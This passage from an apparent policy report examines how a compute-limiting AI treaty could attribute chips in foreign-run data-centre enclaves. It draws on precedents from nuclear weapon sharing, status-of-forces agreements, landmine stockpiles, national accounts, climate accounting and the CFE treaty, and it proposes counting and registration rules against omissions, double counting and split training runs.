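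If Germany joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, it would have to declare the US bombs at Büchel and get the United States to remove them. Germany would have this duty even though only Americans can safely move the bombs, because it consented to their presence and can withdraw that consent. Neither Belarus nor any NATO host has joined, so no government has yet tested the procedure.

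Under Article 2, a host has to declare only whether foreign weapons are present, so it could comply without ever having received a list of the bombs. A similar clause for compute would work like the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on another state's weapons. H, the host, would report that G, the guest state, runs a private hub on H's territory, but not how many chips the hub contains. The clause would not cover extended hubs.

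### A control test applied to an enclave

A control test would assign a hub's chips to whoever could start and stop their work. The table compares the nuclear cases with the hubs. It assumes that Russia keeps the warheads in Belarus, that Russian units operate the Oreshnik and that the extended hub's operator comes from a third state, O.

| Case | Territory | Who can start it | Who can only block it |
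|---|---|---|---|
| B61-12 bombs for German aircraft | Germany | The United States, with a German crew | Germany, by refusing to fly |
| Iskander in Belarus | Belarus | Russia, with a Belarusian crew | Belarus, by refusing to launch |
| Oreshnik in Belarus | Belarus | Russia | Belarus, only by obstructing the Russian units |
| Private hub | H | G | H, by cutting the electricity |
| Extended hub | H | The company from O | H, by cutting the electricity |

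If a compute treaty followed the American reading, H's power to block would not make the chips count as H's. H could therefore host ten large hubs without counting any of them toward its cap.

Shared control would be harder to classify. Britain's Thor missiles of 1958 to 1963 needed a British officer's key to launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead, so neither country could launch an armed missile alone. If H and G each held a key to large training runs, as Belfield's multiparty control would allow, neither could start one alone, and a rule based on who can start the work would not identify which state is responsible.

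The test has some appeal for a limit on training runs, since it makes the state that can prevent a forbidden run responsible for it. But control over chips can change hands much faster than control over bombs. An ally would have to get past the guards and the lock to take over an American bomb, while H's engineers might need only the administrators' passwords to take over a hub. The hypothetical hub would perform about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in one twelve-hour night, which is above the limit in MIRI's drafts. The engineers could return control to the company by morning, and a register that states update every 90 days would show no change.

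A crisis would make this more likely. Under the Saudi draft, the Council of Ministers could end a hub agreement on national security grounds, much as a decision to go to war would end the peacetime rules on NATO's nuclear bombs. H would then have both the chips and a legal claim to run them, when its rivals most wanted to know its total. A cap based only on current control would not have counted those chips toward H's total until then.

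H's power to block is stronger for chips than for bombs. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities cut the mains power to Incirlik for about a week, and the base ran on generators. The outage didn't give Turkey control of the bombs, which can lie in a vault without mains power, whereas a data centre would stop once its backup generators ran out of fuel.

Control of a hub is also harder to observe from outside than control of nuclear weapons. Satellite images can show fences at Asipovichy or cooling equipment at a data centre, but not who has authority to start a launch or a training run. The American guards at Büchel are some physical evidence of control, whereas the person who controls a hub may be using a laptop in another country. Inspectors could examine the access logs and the list of administrators, but an operator could give them an incomplete list or hide a second means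 of access. They would need the operator's cooperation and permission to enter the site before they could determine which state should give that permission.

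## Foreign military bases and status-of-forces agreements

The American personnel who guard the bombs at Büchel work on German soil but are subject to American military law under a status-of-forces agreement, a treaty on the rights and duties of one state's troops on another state's territory. The host keeps the land, and the two states divide jurisdiction over the people. Governments have used such agreements for more than seventy years, so there is a long record of how two legal systems apply at one site. That record includes a dispute over whether several allies had to declare American landmines kept on their soil.

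### How NATO divides jurisdiction

The 1951 *North Atlantic Treaty Status of Forces Agreement* (Government of Canada, 1953) calls the host the "receiving State" and the troops' own country the "sending State". Article II requires visiting troops to respect the host's law. Article VII divides criminal cases according to whose law an act breaks. If the act is a crime under the law of only one of the two states, only that state may prosecute. For example, an American soldier who disobeys an order in Germany has usually broken no German law, so only the United States may prosecute.

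Theft, assault and many other acts break both laws, and then both states have jurisdiction. The sending state goes first if the offence harms only its own property, security or personnel, or if it arises from official duty. The host goes first in every other case. The state with the first right can waive it, and hosts often have. In the year to November 1961, foreign authorities did so in 58 per cent of cases involving American personnel, according to the U.S. Senate's *Operation of Article VII, NATO Status of Forces Treaty*. (The figure seems to include some hosts outside NATO.)

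The official-duty rule can keep very serious cases out of the host state's courts. In February 1998, an American military jet flying too low near Cavalese, in northern Italy, cut a cable car's cable and killed 20 people. Italian prosecutors wanted to try the crew, but the United States had the first right to prosecute because the flight was official duty. An American court-martial acquitted the pilot of manslaughter.

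Article VIII sets a different rule for compensation. The host settles claims by third parties as it would settle claims against its own forces. If one sending state alone is responsible, the host recovers 75 per cent from that state. Italy paid the Cavalese families on this basis, and the United States reimbursed three-quarters of the amount.

The visiting force may also police the premises it occupies. Outside the fence, its military police can act only by arrangement with the host.

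### The same split in a data hall

Article VII could be adapted to the hypothetical extended hub, with the guest state G as the sending state and the host H as the receiving state. There is no known proposal to do this for a data centre.

| Conduct in the hub | Matching rule in Article VII | State that would act first |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks G's law only | Exclusive jurisdiction | G |
| Breaks H's law only | Exclusive jurisdiction | H |
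| An engineer steals G's own data, which both laws forbid | Offence solely against the sending state | G |
| The operator runs a job above the treaty's limit as part of its normal work, which both laws forbid | Official duty | G |
| An engineer secretly sells computing time to an outsider, which both laws forbid | Any other offence | H |

This split would help enforce a compute treaty. If H had made the treaty's limit part of its law and G had not, H alone could prosecute a forbidden training run, so G's lax law would not create one of Belfield's compute havens. But this works on a base because the host's law still applies there, whereas in a Saudi hub the guest's law would replace much of the host's.

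The official-duty rule would have a much worse effect, because it would give the first right of jurisdiction over a forbidden training run to G, the state most likely to have approved the run or to benefit from it. The 1951 agreement also does not specify who decides what counts as official duty, and allies have argued for decades over whether a certificate from the sending state's commander settles the matter. A compute treaty that divided jurisdiction the same way would probably need to exclude breaches of the cap from the official-duty rule.

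Sharing evidence would be easier to arrange. Article VII obliges the two states to help each other investigate offences and to hand over objects connected with them. In a hub, those objects would include the operator's logs.

Article VII determines which state prosecutes people, but the agreement has no rule on which state accounts for equipment. H and G could therefore adopt the whole agreement and still disagree about which of them declares the chips.

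### Guantánamo and the Cyprus base areas

An ordinary foreign base, such as the American air base at Ramstein in Germany, is on the host state's territory and under its sovereignty. What the visiting force may do there depends on its state's agreement with the host, which can change. In 1963, Australia gave the United States exclusive use of land at North West Cape for a naval communication station, which is closer in function to a data centre than an airfield is. A 1975 amendment made the station a joint facility that both countries' forces would operate. Any computers there would have remained on Australian territory, but control of them would have passed from the United States alone to the two states jointly.

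Guantánamo Bay is a more extreme case. Under a 1903 lease, the United States recognises Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" over the land, while Cuba consents to American "complete jurisdiction and control". A 1934 treaty keeps the lease in force until both governments agree to end it or the United States leaves. Cuba's government has wanted the Americans out since the 1959 revolution but has no legal way to end the lease alone.

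In *Boumediene v Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo could ask an American court to review their detention. The government had argued that they couldn't, because Cuba was sovereign there. The Court accepted that Cuba had legal sovereignty but gave more weight to practical control, and wrote that "in every practical sense Guantanamo is not abroad". It contrasted the base with a prison in occupied Germany after the Second World War, where the United States had shared authority with its allies. The majority also worried that the government could otherwise escape the Constitution by giving up formal sovereignty over a place and leasing it back.

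That ruling concerns American constitutional rights, so it doesn't bind other states or settle who answers for equipment under a treaty. Still, its reasoning suggests that a guest state running a hub abroad may not be able to disclaim it just because the land belongs to another state. Guantánamo is also the hardest case for a purely territorial rule. Under such a rule, if the United States put 100,000 chips there, Cuba would have to count them even though it couldn't see or remove them.

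The Sovereign Base Areas of Akrotiri and Dhekelia, in Cyprus, avoid that problem because Britain kept sovereignty over them when Cyprus became independent in 1960. They cover about 3 per cent of the island and have their own courts and police, though their laws follow Cyprus's as far as possible. Territory, jurisdiction and control would all be grounds for holding Britain responsible for a military data centre there.

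A commercial AI company could not easily use either place. When Cyprus became independent, Britain declared that it would not allow civilian commercial or industrial enterprises in the base areas unless they were connected with military needs. The Guantánamo lease forbids commercial enterprises too. (The base has had a McDonald's since the 1980s all the same.)

### How far host officials may enter

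Germany has negotiated some of the more generous entry rights among host states. A supplementary agreement of 1959 added detailed rules for NATO forces in Germany, and the governments revised it in 1993. Since the revision took effect, German law has applied to the use of bases, except for internal matters with no foreseeable effect on outsiders. German officials may enter bases after giving notice if their duties require it, and immediately in an emergency. The visiting force can accompany them and keep them away from classified rooms, equipment and documents.

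Similar terms for a hub might let H's officials count racks. But the exception for secrets could make that right useless, because G or the operator could classify the hall with the newest chips.

Japan's rights are narrower. A 2015 environmental agreement with the United States lets Japanese officials request entry to an American base after a spill, and to survey land that the United States is about to return. The United States must consider a request but may refuse it, for instance if a visit would interfere with military operations. The procedure for spills starts when the American side provides information about one. Japanese officials were allowed into the Futenma air station in Okinawa in April 2020, after firefighting foam leaked there. Okinawa's government asked for years to look for the source of similar chemicals in the local water at nearby Kadena Air Base, with much less success.

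An entry right like Japan's would be nearly useless for checking a compute cap. H could enter after the operator reported a problem, but an operator hiding chips would have no reason to report them.

### American landmines on allied soil

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses almost the same test as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article 4, reproduced in Landmine Monitor's *Stockpile Destruction*, gives each party four years to destroy all stockpiled mines that "it owns or possesses, or that are under its jurisdiction or control". The United States did not join, but it stored mines in countries that had, and each host had to decide whether American mines in an American depot met the test.

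In 2000, Human Rights Watch counted twelve countries where the United States stored mines or had stored them in the past. Seven of these countries were parties to the treaty. American officials refused to comment on the types, locations or quantities of mines. The table takes its estimates from Landmine Monitor (2002) and its outcomes from Landmine Monitor (2004). Landmine Monitor is the research project of the campaign that had pressed for the ban, and Human Rights Watch helped prepare its work, so these sources are not independent of each other.

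| Host | Foreign mines | Host's position | Known outcome by 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 123,000 American | The mines must leave by the treaty deadline | Removed in November 2002 |
| Japan | 115,000 American | Not under its jurisdiction or control | No removal reported |
| Germany | 112,000 American | Not under its jurisdiction or control | No removal reported |
| Qatar | 11,000 American | The same, informally | No removal reported |
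| United Kingdom (Diego Garcia) | 10,000 American | Not under its jurisdiction or control; later, no mines there | Britain cited American assurances that there were none |
| Tajikistan | 18,200 Russian | Declared the number to the United Nations | Still there |

In May 2002, Germany gave the fullest legal argument. It considered the treaty "not applicable to allied forces" permanently in Germany under a 1954 convention, unless the sending state had joined the treaty. On that reading, American weapons were outside German jurisdiction and control, and Germany would neither comment on their storage nor report them.

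One weakness in the argument is that Germany's jurisdiction over a depot on German land can't sensibly depend on whether the depot's user has signed a different treaty. Article 9 is a further difficulty because it requires each party to prevent banned activities by persons "or on territory under its jurisdiction or control", as quoted in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Reporting Formats for Article 7* (2020). By 2002, German law also applied to the use of the bases. Germany's reading is easier to defend if "jurisdiction" means the power to enforce, because German police could not simply have entered an American depot and seized the mines.

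Japan took the same view of the stocks and extended it to transport. Its foreign ministry wrote in October 2001 that Japan had no responsibility to prevent American forces from transporting mines.

Norway was bound by the same 1951 agreement on visiting forces as Germany but did the opposite. It had destroyed its own 160,000 mines by 1996, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Norway*. In 1998, the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, told Norway's foreign minister that the United States must not undermine its ability to meet its security obligations, "including those to Norway" (Albright (1998), in *Brev fra den amerikanske utenriksministeren Madeleine K Albrigth til utenriksminister Knut Vollebæk*). Norway nevertheless disclosed the American mines stockpiled there in its report under the Mine Ban Convention. It then agreed with the United States that the mines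 would leave by 1 March 2003, Norway's deadline for destroying stockpiles, and they left about three months early.

Norwegians look after much of the American equipment in Norway's storage caves, which may have made it harder for Norway to deny that it had control. But Italy and Spain, like Norway, had American mines removed, so the NATO status-of-forces agreement did not prevent a host state from treating the mines as its responsibility.

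Britain's position changed several times. In May 1998, a defence minister ruled out any deployment of mines by foreign forces in Britain or its overseas territories, but told the House of Lords that the government was still considering the law on storage (Hansard 1998). The doubt concerned Diego Garcia, an island in the British Indian Ocean Territory with a large American base. In March 2000, Foreign Office minister Keith Vaz said that there were no American mines on the island itself. The United States kept "munitions of various kinds" on warships anchored offshore, but he said that these ships had state immunity and were "outside the UK's jurisdiction and control" (Hansard 2000).

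Campaigners took this as an admission that the ships carried mines, which goes further than what Vaz said. Richard Lloyd of the UK Working Group on Landmines called it a breach of the treaty's spirit, if not its letter. Abrams (2000) reports in *Landmines being stored by US in British waters* that Frank Cook, who chaired a parliamentary group on landmines, thought ships in British territorial waters must be within British jurisdiction. Cook had a point, because a warship's immunity, like an embassy's, doesn't change which state's territory it is in.

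The distinction between ship and shore was also hard to maintain in practice. In *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002), Landmine Monitor asked what would happen if crews moved the mines ashore and loaded them onto aircraft bound for Afghanistan. In March 2002, the Foreign Office told Parliament that, according to its legal advice, transit across British territory would breach the treaty. It also said that no American mines had passed through the territory during operations in Afghanistan.

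When an MP asked in January 2003 what jurisdiction Britain had over American mines on Diego Garcia, the minister replied that there were none there, without addressing jurisdiction (Hansard (2003)). In February, he cited American assurances that none had been stored on the island in 2001 or 2002, as Hansard reports. Those assurances and the campaign's estimate of 10,000 could both be right if the mines were on ships. According to Hansard, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, later said that officials had raised the subject at annual talks and received a new assurance, but neither he nor the minister mentioned a British inspection in these answers.

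Britain can have difficulty getting its own officials onto the US base on Diego Garcia. In 2024, the United States refused to accommodate a British judge who needed to visit the island for a case about stranded asylum seekers, according to Leigh Day, a law firm that represents some of them. But the court sat there later that year.

The campaign against mines argued that any party that allowed foreign mine stocks on its territory violated the treaty's spirit, and also its letter if it had jurisdiction or control over them. Human Rights Watch added that storage might break Article 1, under which parties must never "assist" anyone in a banned activity. Other governments read the treaty more strictly than Germany did. Brazil considered that the ban covered foreign-owned mines, and Turkey considered that storing them on its soil would be a breach. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

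About 227,000 mines were in two countries that had joined the treaty. On the German and Japanese reading, no state had a duty under it to destroy or even report them, because the owner had not joined and the hosts denied having jurisdiction or control. A compute treaty with the same wording could produce the same result if G did not join and H hosted G's hub.

The wording may matter less than what the two governments want. The later convention on cluster munitions requires parties to destroy stocks under their "jurisdiction *and* control", a narrower duty than the mine treaty's. Yet Britain announced in 2010 that no foreign cluster munitions remained on its territory, including Diego Garcia, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*. The United States had helped by deciding that it no longer needed the stocks there.

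Diego Garcia might also have become a case in which three different states held territory, delegated jurisdiction and control, much as in an extended hub. Under a treaty that Britain and Mauritius signed in 2025, Mauritius would have sovereignty and Britain would exercise Mauritius's "rights and authorities" on the island, according to a memorandum by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. American forces would continue to run the base. In April 2026, however, a member of the House of Lords welcomed the scrapping of the bill on the treaty (Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026)).

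### Soldiers and companies

Military bases are a much better comparison for a private hub, which G itself would run, than for an extended hub. H could repeat Germany's argument almost word for word, replacing the 1954 convention with the hub agreement.

H would have little basis for denying jurisdiction over an extended hub unless the hub agreement created new immunities for the company. Germany relied on a treaty about foreign forces and Britain on the immunity of foreign warships, but a company's engineers are not a force and its chips are not state property. Even the 1951 agreement covers civilians only if a visiting armed service employs them, and it excludes people who are nationals of the host or ordinarily live there. If an American base in Saudi Arabia operated on NATO terms, a Saudi engineer working there would remain under Saudi jurisdiction.

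But it would also be harder to make a company comply. Norway needed only the US government's agreement to have 123,000 mines removed, because the American armed forces owned them and had to follow orders. If H wanted the extended hub's chips gone, G could withdraw its law and protection but might have no power to make a company from O ship the machines out. H would then have to negotiate with the company or seize chips it had promised to leave alone.

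## Compute counted twice or not at all

Germany and Japan denied having jurisdiction or control over the American mines on their soil, so no state listed those mines under the mine-ban treaty. Chips in an enclave could go uncounted in the same way. Under a compute cap, they could also be counted more than once.

A chip is double counted when two or more states include it in their totals under the same cap, and omitted when no state includes it. Both errors can occur even when every state reports honestly, because states may use different grounds for attributing chips.

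### One hub, four possible totals

Suppose H holds 400,000 H100-equivalents of its own, G holds 900,000 and O holds 2,000,000. The extended hub holds another 100,000, so the true total is 3.4 million.

If the treaty doesn't specify the basis for counting compute, H could count the hub because it is on H's territory, G because G's law governs it, and O because a company from O owns the chips. The declarations would then add up to 3.6 million. Each state could instead choose a basis that excludes the hub. H could say that G's law governs the hub, G that the hub is on H's territory, and O that the chips are neither on O's territory nor under O's law. The declarations would then add up to 3.3 million.

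The reported sum is

$$S = T + (k - 1) \times E$$

where $T$ is the true total, $E$ is the size of the hub and $k$ is the number of states that count it. Only $k = 1$ gives the right answer.

| Who counts the hub | H declares | G declares | O declares | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400,000 | 900,000 | 2,000,000 | 3.3 million |
| H only | 500,000 | 900,000 | 2,000,000 | 3.4 million |
| G only | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 3.4 million |
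| O only | 400,000 | 900,000 | 2,100,000 | 3.4 million |
| H and G | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 3.5 million |
| All three | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,100,000 | 3.6 million |

The verification body couldn't tell from a total of 3.5 million alone whether two states had counted the hub or one of them had bought 100,000 new chips. Errors can also cancel out. If H hosted a second hub of the same size, the true total would be 3.5 million, and the declarations would add up to that if two states counted the first hub and nobody counted the second. Inspectors would have to compare lists of individual chips to find the mistake.

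### Why H and G would each point to the other

The earlier hypothetical gave every state the same cap of one million. Suppose instead that H's cap is 450,000 H100-equivalents and G's is 950,000. Each has room for 50,000 more, but the hub has 100,000, so whichever state counted it would be 50,000 over its cap. H would therefore argue that governing law decides which state counts the hub, and G would argue that territory does. Under a clause like "within their jurisdiction", both arguments would be plausible.

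O could count the hub toward its cap if the cap were at least 2.1 million. But it would have little reason to volunteer, since the hub would use up room under the cap that O could fill with chips at home.

While governments were still negotiating the caps, each might instead want to count the hub as its own. Suppose they agreed to set each state's cap 10 per cent above its first-year declaration. H would gain by counting the hub, because declaring 500,000 would give it a cap of 550,000. If H later persuaded the others that the hub was G's, its total would fall to 400,000 and it could buy another 150,000. If all three states claimed the hub in the first year, their caps would add up to 3.96 million instead of 3.74 million. The parties would need to agree on the basis for attribution before any of them made a first declaration.

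### What an omission is worth

In this example an omission hides only about 3 per cent of the chips, but 3 per cent is enough for a great deal of training. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the hub's chips would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's drafts, in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{100{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4} \approx 25{,}300 \text{ seconds}$$

or about seven hours. (Scher and colleagues' figure of under three hours assumes faster machines.) In a year the hub could complete about 1,250 such runs.

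If H and G both counted the hub, one of them would have to give up as many as 100,000 chips that the treaty was meant to allow. Double counting is safer than omitting the hub because nothing would be hidden, but a government that had to switch off lawful data centres would not tolerate it for long.

A smaller omission would slow a violator without stopping it. Ten thousand hidden H100-equivalents would need about 70 hours to reach the same limit. A cap on capacity therefore affects how soon a state could complete a forbidden run, and a treaty would need a separate limit on training to prevent the run altogether.

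### Splitting a training run

A developer can't get round a cap on capacity by spreading its chips over several sites, because the number of chips stays the same. But it might get round a cap on single training runs by splitting a run between sites. Suppose a company wants to train a model with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the limit, and rents four hubs in four host states. Each hub performs $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which takes a little over five hours. If each host reported only the work done on its own territory, the verification body would receive four reports of runs under the limit.

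Developers already train single models across several sites. Google used chips in several data centres for Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a much smaller model, INTELLECT-1, on machines on three continents. It had 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens (fragments of text). The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts the run at about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That is small by commercial standards, but states would have to report it under MIRI's drafts.

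Long-distance links are slower than the cables inside a data centre, which makes it harder to train a very large model across distant hubs. But the hubs don't have to work at the same time. One could train a model for five hours and send the file to the next, until all four had taken a turn.

MIRI's drafts partly close this gap, because they define chips that work together on a job as one cluster, wherever the chips are. But someone still has to know that the four jobs are parts of a single job. Each host would see at most its own share, and the guest states might see nothing.

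The same run could also be counted more than once. If H, G and O each reported the full $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, an official who took the reports for parts of one larger run would add them up to $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ and suspect a breach. To fix both errors, the verification body would need one entry for each run, with the sites listed under it. Changing the rule on which state owns the chips would not fix either error.

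### How statisticians treat embassies and bases

To count capacity, governments can borrow from national accounts, the official statistics behind figures such as gross domestic product. National accountants have long had to count things on foreign-run land, and they must assign every company, household and government office to a single economy. The current international standard is the 2025 System of National Accounts, which was adopted without a vote in June 2025, according to the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025).

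A draft chapter of the manual, the UN Statistics Division's *Chapter 5 (2025 SNA) / Chapter 4 (BPM7)*, assigns embassies, consulates, military bases and scientific stations to the state that uses them. These "territorial enclaves" must be clearly demarcated areas that a government owns or rents with the host's formal agreement. Eurostat's *Glossary:Economic territory* (2021) includes a country's enclaves abroad in its economic territory and excludes foreign enclaves at home. If both countries follow this rule, an embassy appears in only one set of accounts.

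The draft chapter justifies this by treating embassies and bases as extensions of the home government's territory under international law. The English court's ruling on the Egyptian consulate showed that this is legally wrong. The statistics still work because they depend on both countries following the same convention, not on its legal accuracy.

A private hub would fit the definition of an enclave well, so a treaty that copied the method would count its chips as G's. An extended hub would not fit the definition, because a company would be using it. If a foreign company runs a site for a year or more without setting up a local subsidiary, statisticians treat the site as a separate business resident in the country where it stands. They also include free-trade zones and offshore financial centres in the host's figures, even where separate laws apply. No one wrote that rule with foreign law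 in mind, but by analogy H would count the extended hub's chips as its own even though G's law applies there.

When two governments both have effective economic control of a zone, statisticians can treat it as an economy of its own or divide its businesses between the two countries, in equal shares or by some measure of activity. The UN Statistics Division asks the two countries to consult each other so that there are "no gaps or overlaps". If H and G shared the hub equally, H's total would be 450,000 and G's 950,000, so both would be exactly at their caps and the sum would still be 3.4 million. Sharing works less well for inspections, because access to a chip can't be split between two states the way a count can.

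An international organisation counts as its own economic territory, so its premises are not included in any country's accounts. If several governments built a joint AI laboratory with that status, no national total would include its chips, and a treaty would have to list the laboratory separately and give it its own cap.

National accounts have two weaknesses as a model. Governments gain little by disclaiming an embassy, so the system has never had to withstand the pressure that a cap would put on H and G. The accounts also assign assets according to where the owner is based, rather than where the machines are. The draft chapter notes that a shipping company may lease its vessels from an owner in another economy. If the hub's operator leased its chips from a finance firm in a fourth country, the chips could appear among that country's assets even though they had never been there. A compute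 treaty could borrow the paired addition and subtraction, but it would need its own list of chips.

### Leaving a disputed category out

Governments chose a simpler approach for international flights and shipping in greenhouse-gas inventories. Under the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a country excludes emissions from fuel used on journeys between countries from its national total and reports them separately. Emissions from domestic flights still count toward the total.

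The omission began when governments failed to agree on attribution. In 1996 the secretariat of the UN climate convention set out eight options, which included assigning the emissions to the country that sold the fuel, the country of the airline or shipping company, the country of departure or arrival, or the country whose airspace or waters the journey crossed. These resemble the grounds for attributing compute in an enclave, which include territory and ownership. Governments didn't adopt any of the eight as a binding rule. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 instead required industrialised countries to work through the UN's aviation and shipping agencies.

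These emissions are now roughly 3 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. Scientists include them in global totals, but they are missing from the sum of the national totals.

If a compute treaty took this approach, H would report the hub on a separate line. The verification body would know about all 3.4 million H100-equivalents, but the caps would apply to only 3.3 million. This is better than not knowing about the hub, but it would give every state near its cap a reason to move chips into enclaves, which is much easier than turning a domestic flight into an international one. H could host ten hubs of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and the caps would miss a million. The separate line would be safe only if it had its own limit, and it would probably work best as a stopgap while two governments argued over a particular hub.

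### Moving an entry from one state to another

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, one country can pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own target. The cuts also lower emissions in the country where they take place, so without a further rule they would count towards both countries' targets. Article 6 therefore requires countries to avoid double counting, and the parties agreed on detailed rules in Glasgow in 2021.

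The method is a corresponding adjustment. The seller adds the tonnes it has sold to the emissions figure it compares with its target, and the buyer subtracts the same number. In the first such transfer, around the start of 2024, Switzerland bought about 1,900 tonnes of emissions savings from electric buses in Bangkok, and Thailand has to add those tonnes back. Neither country changes its inventory of physical emissions, because the adjustments belong to a separate calculation.

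For chips, each state would start with an inventory of everything on its territory, and then adjust it:

$$A = L - X + M$$

Here $L$ is the compute in the state, $X$ is hosted compute that another state has agreed to count, $M$ is compute abroad that this state has agreed to count, and $A$ is the adjusted total, which is compared with the treaty cap. H starts with 500,000. If G accepts the hub, H subtracts 100,000 and G adds 100,000. Every $X$ for one state is an $M$ for another, so the adjusted totals always add up to 3.4 million.

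This works only if H can't subtract the hub until G has added it. The chips then stay in H's total during a dispute instead of going uncounted. H would be 50,000 over its cap until it removed some chips or found a state willing to count them, so it would have a strong reason to settle the question in the hub agreement before the first chip arrived. If G had not joined the treaty, H could not subtract the hub, because no state would make the matching addition.

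Adjustments should be easier for chips than for emissions. Emissions savings are measured against a baseline of what would otherwise have happened, and Swiss critics argued that Bangkok's buses would have gone electric without Swiss money. Governments would have no such baseline to dispute for chips, which are physical objects with a location.

The Paris rules let a country with a single-year target use its average annual transfers over a longer period. Copying this rule would be dangerous. If H and G could average their holdings over a year, H could run 200,000 H100-equivalents above its cap for three months, train whatever it wanted, and make up for the excess later.

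### Two ceilings for the same tank

The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals, designed a system even closer to what an enclave needs. The original 1990 treaty set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led bloc. The parties later agreed to replace these with limits for each state in the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

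Each state would have a national ceiling for its own weapons anywhere in the area. A state with land in the area would also have a territorial ceiling for all the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on its soil, including foreign ones. Germany could own 3,444 tanks and have 4,704 on its territory. Luxembourg could own none but host 143. The United States could keep 1,812 tanks in Europe and had no territorial ceiling, since none of its land was in the area. Poland's two ceilings were equal, as were Russia's, so neither state had permanent room for foreign tanks once it had its full number of its own.

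An American tank in Germany would have counted once against the American national ceiling and once against the German territorial ceiling. This is not double counting, because nobody adds the two counts together. The national ceilings for tanks total 35,574 and the territorial ceilings total 36,217, so either set alone would have limited the number of tanks in Europe.

The parties could also have checked owners' reports against hosts' reports. Every three months, each owner would report how many of its tanks were in each country, and each host would report how many foreign tanks it had and whose they were. A host that let another state use its spare room ("headroom") would have to tell the other parties the maximum number of tanks and the dates, and could not promise the same room twice.

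If the treaty assigned extended hubs to the guest state on the national side, the same two columns would look like this for the hypothetical hub.

| State | National count | Territorial count |
|---|---|---|
| H | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| G | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| O | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Sum | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |

If G left the hub out, the national column would fall to 3.3 million, and H's report would show where the missing chips were. If G and O both counted it, the national column would rise to 3.5 million. The territorial ceiling would also stop H from hosting an unlimited number of foreign hubs just because other states had agreed to count them.

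States could also transfer allowances. Under the OSCE text, a state could generally raise a ceiling only if another state lowered its own in the same category. If a treaty with a single territorial cap adopted this rule, G could give H 50,000 of its allowance. H's cap would rise to 500,000 and G's would fall to 900,000. Both states would then comply with the hub counted in H's total, and the overall limit would not change.

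The method requires knowing which state each item belongs to. The adapted treaty refers to a state's tanks as "its" tanks without a test for ownership, which was reasonable because armies own their tanks. A compute treaty would have to choose G or O for an extended hub, or the original dispute would recur in the national column. It could also borrow the adapted treaty's requirement that every weapon in the limited categories be "accounted for and controlled by a State Party". Under that treaty, a state that could not exercise its authority over a weapon was still bound by its obligations. The drafters may have been thinking of breakaway regions such as Transdniestria, but the clause would also suit a host that had promised not to enter a hub.

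Several of the exemptions would be far too generous for chips. The adapted treaty exempted weapons used only for research and development. Since training a new AI model is research and development, that exemption could cover most of what a compute treaty was meant to limit. A state could also exceed its territorial ceiling for a military exercise, with stricter reporting only after 42 days. In that time the hub could perform about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough for more than 140 runs at the limit in MIRI's drafts.

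Nobody has tested the two ceilings, because the adapted treaty never entered into force. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* reports that all the CFE parties had to ratify it, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine did. Ukraine never deposited the document needed to complete its ratification. NATO's members refused to ratify the treaty until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Moldova and Georgia, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Russia left the original treaty on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend it.

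This failure came from a dispute over foreign forces on the territory of states that wanted them gone, not from the counting method. The original treaty had simpler ceilings but also relied on declared numbers and inspections, and Graef estimates that it contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons. States can evidently count heavy weapons across a continent, but this doesn't prove that they could keep two columns consistent.

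### The data a chip count would need

For a cap on capacity, the best method to borrow is the two CFE columns, linked by corresponding adjustments. H would list every chip on its soil, including those in hubs. Another state could then add a hub to its national count, and H could subtract that hub from its own national count but never from its territorial count. This is similar to the nuclear transfer rule, which keeps the exporter responsible until the importer takes over, except that the chips would not have to move.

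States would need more detail than totals. For each hub, the list would have to give the site, the model and serial number of every chip, the owner, the operator, the governing law, the state that agreed to count the hub and the date it agreed. No single state is likely to have all this information. Besides the operator's inventory and H's register of hubs, the parties might need proof of ownership from a leasing company in another country. Both G and H would also have to file the agreement assigning the hub.

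Everyone would also have to measure chips the same way. If G used Nvidia's headline speed and H didn't, the same hub would appear as 200,000 H100-equivalents in G's report and 100,000 in H's. A table with a fixed conversion rate for each chip model would prevent this, and the verification body would have to add new models as they came out.

Quarterly reports might be enough to track hardware, since even a fast builder needs months to fill a data hall. But a hub's legal status can change in a day. In the example, H's national count would jump from 400,000 to 500,000 on the day G's law lapsed, putting H in breach even though it had bought no chips. The treaty could allow a short period to correct the breach, but only if the extra chips stayed switched off until then.

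None of these records would reveal the four-hub training run. To make it visible, the developer would have to register the run once, under a single registration number, with the total FLOP planned and the share for each site. Each host would then report the work its hub had done under that number. The verification body could compare the shares with the total and look for jobs with no number.

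## Inviolability of data embassies as a barrier to inspection

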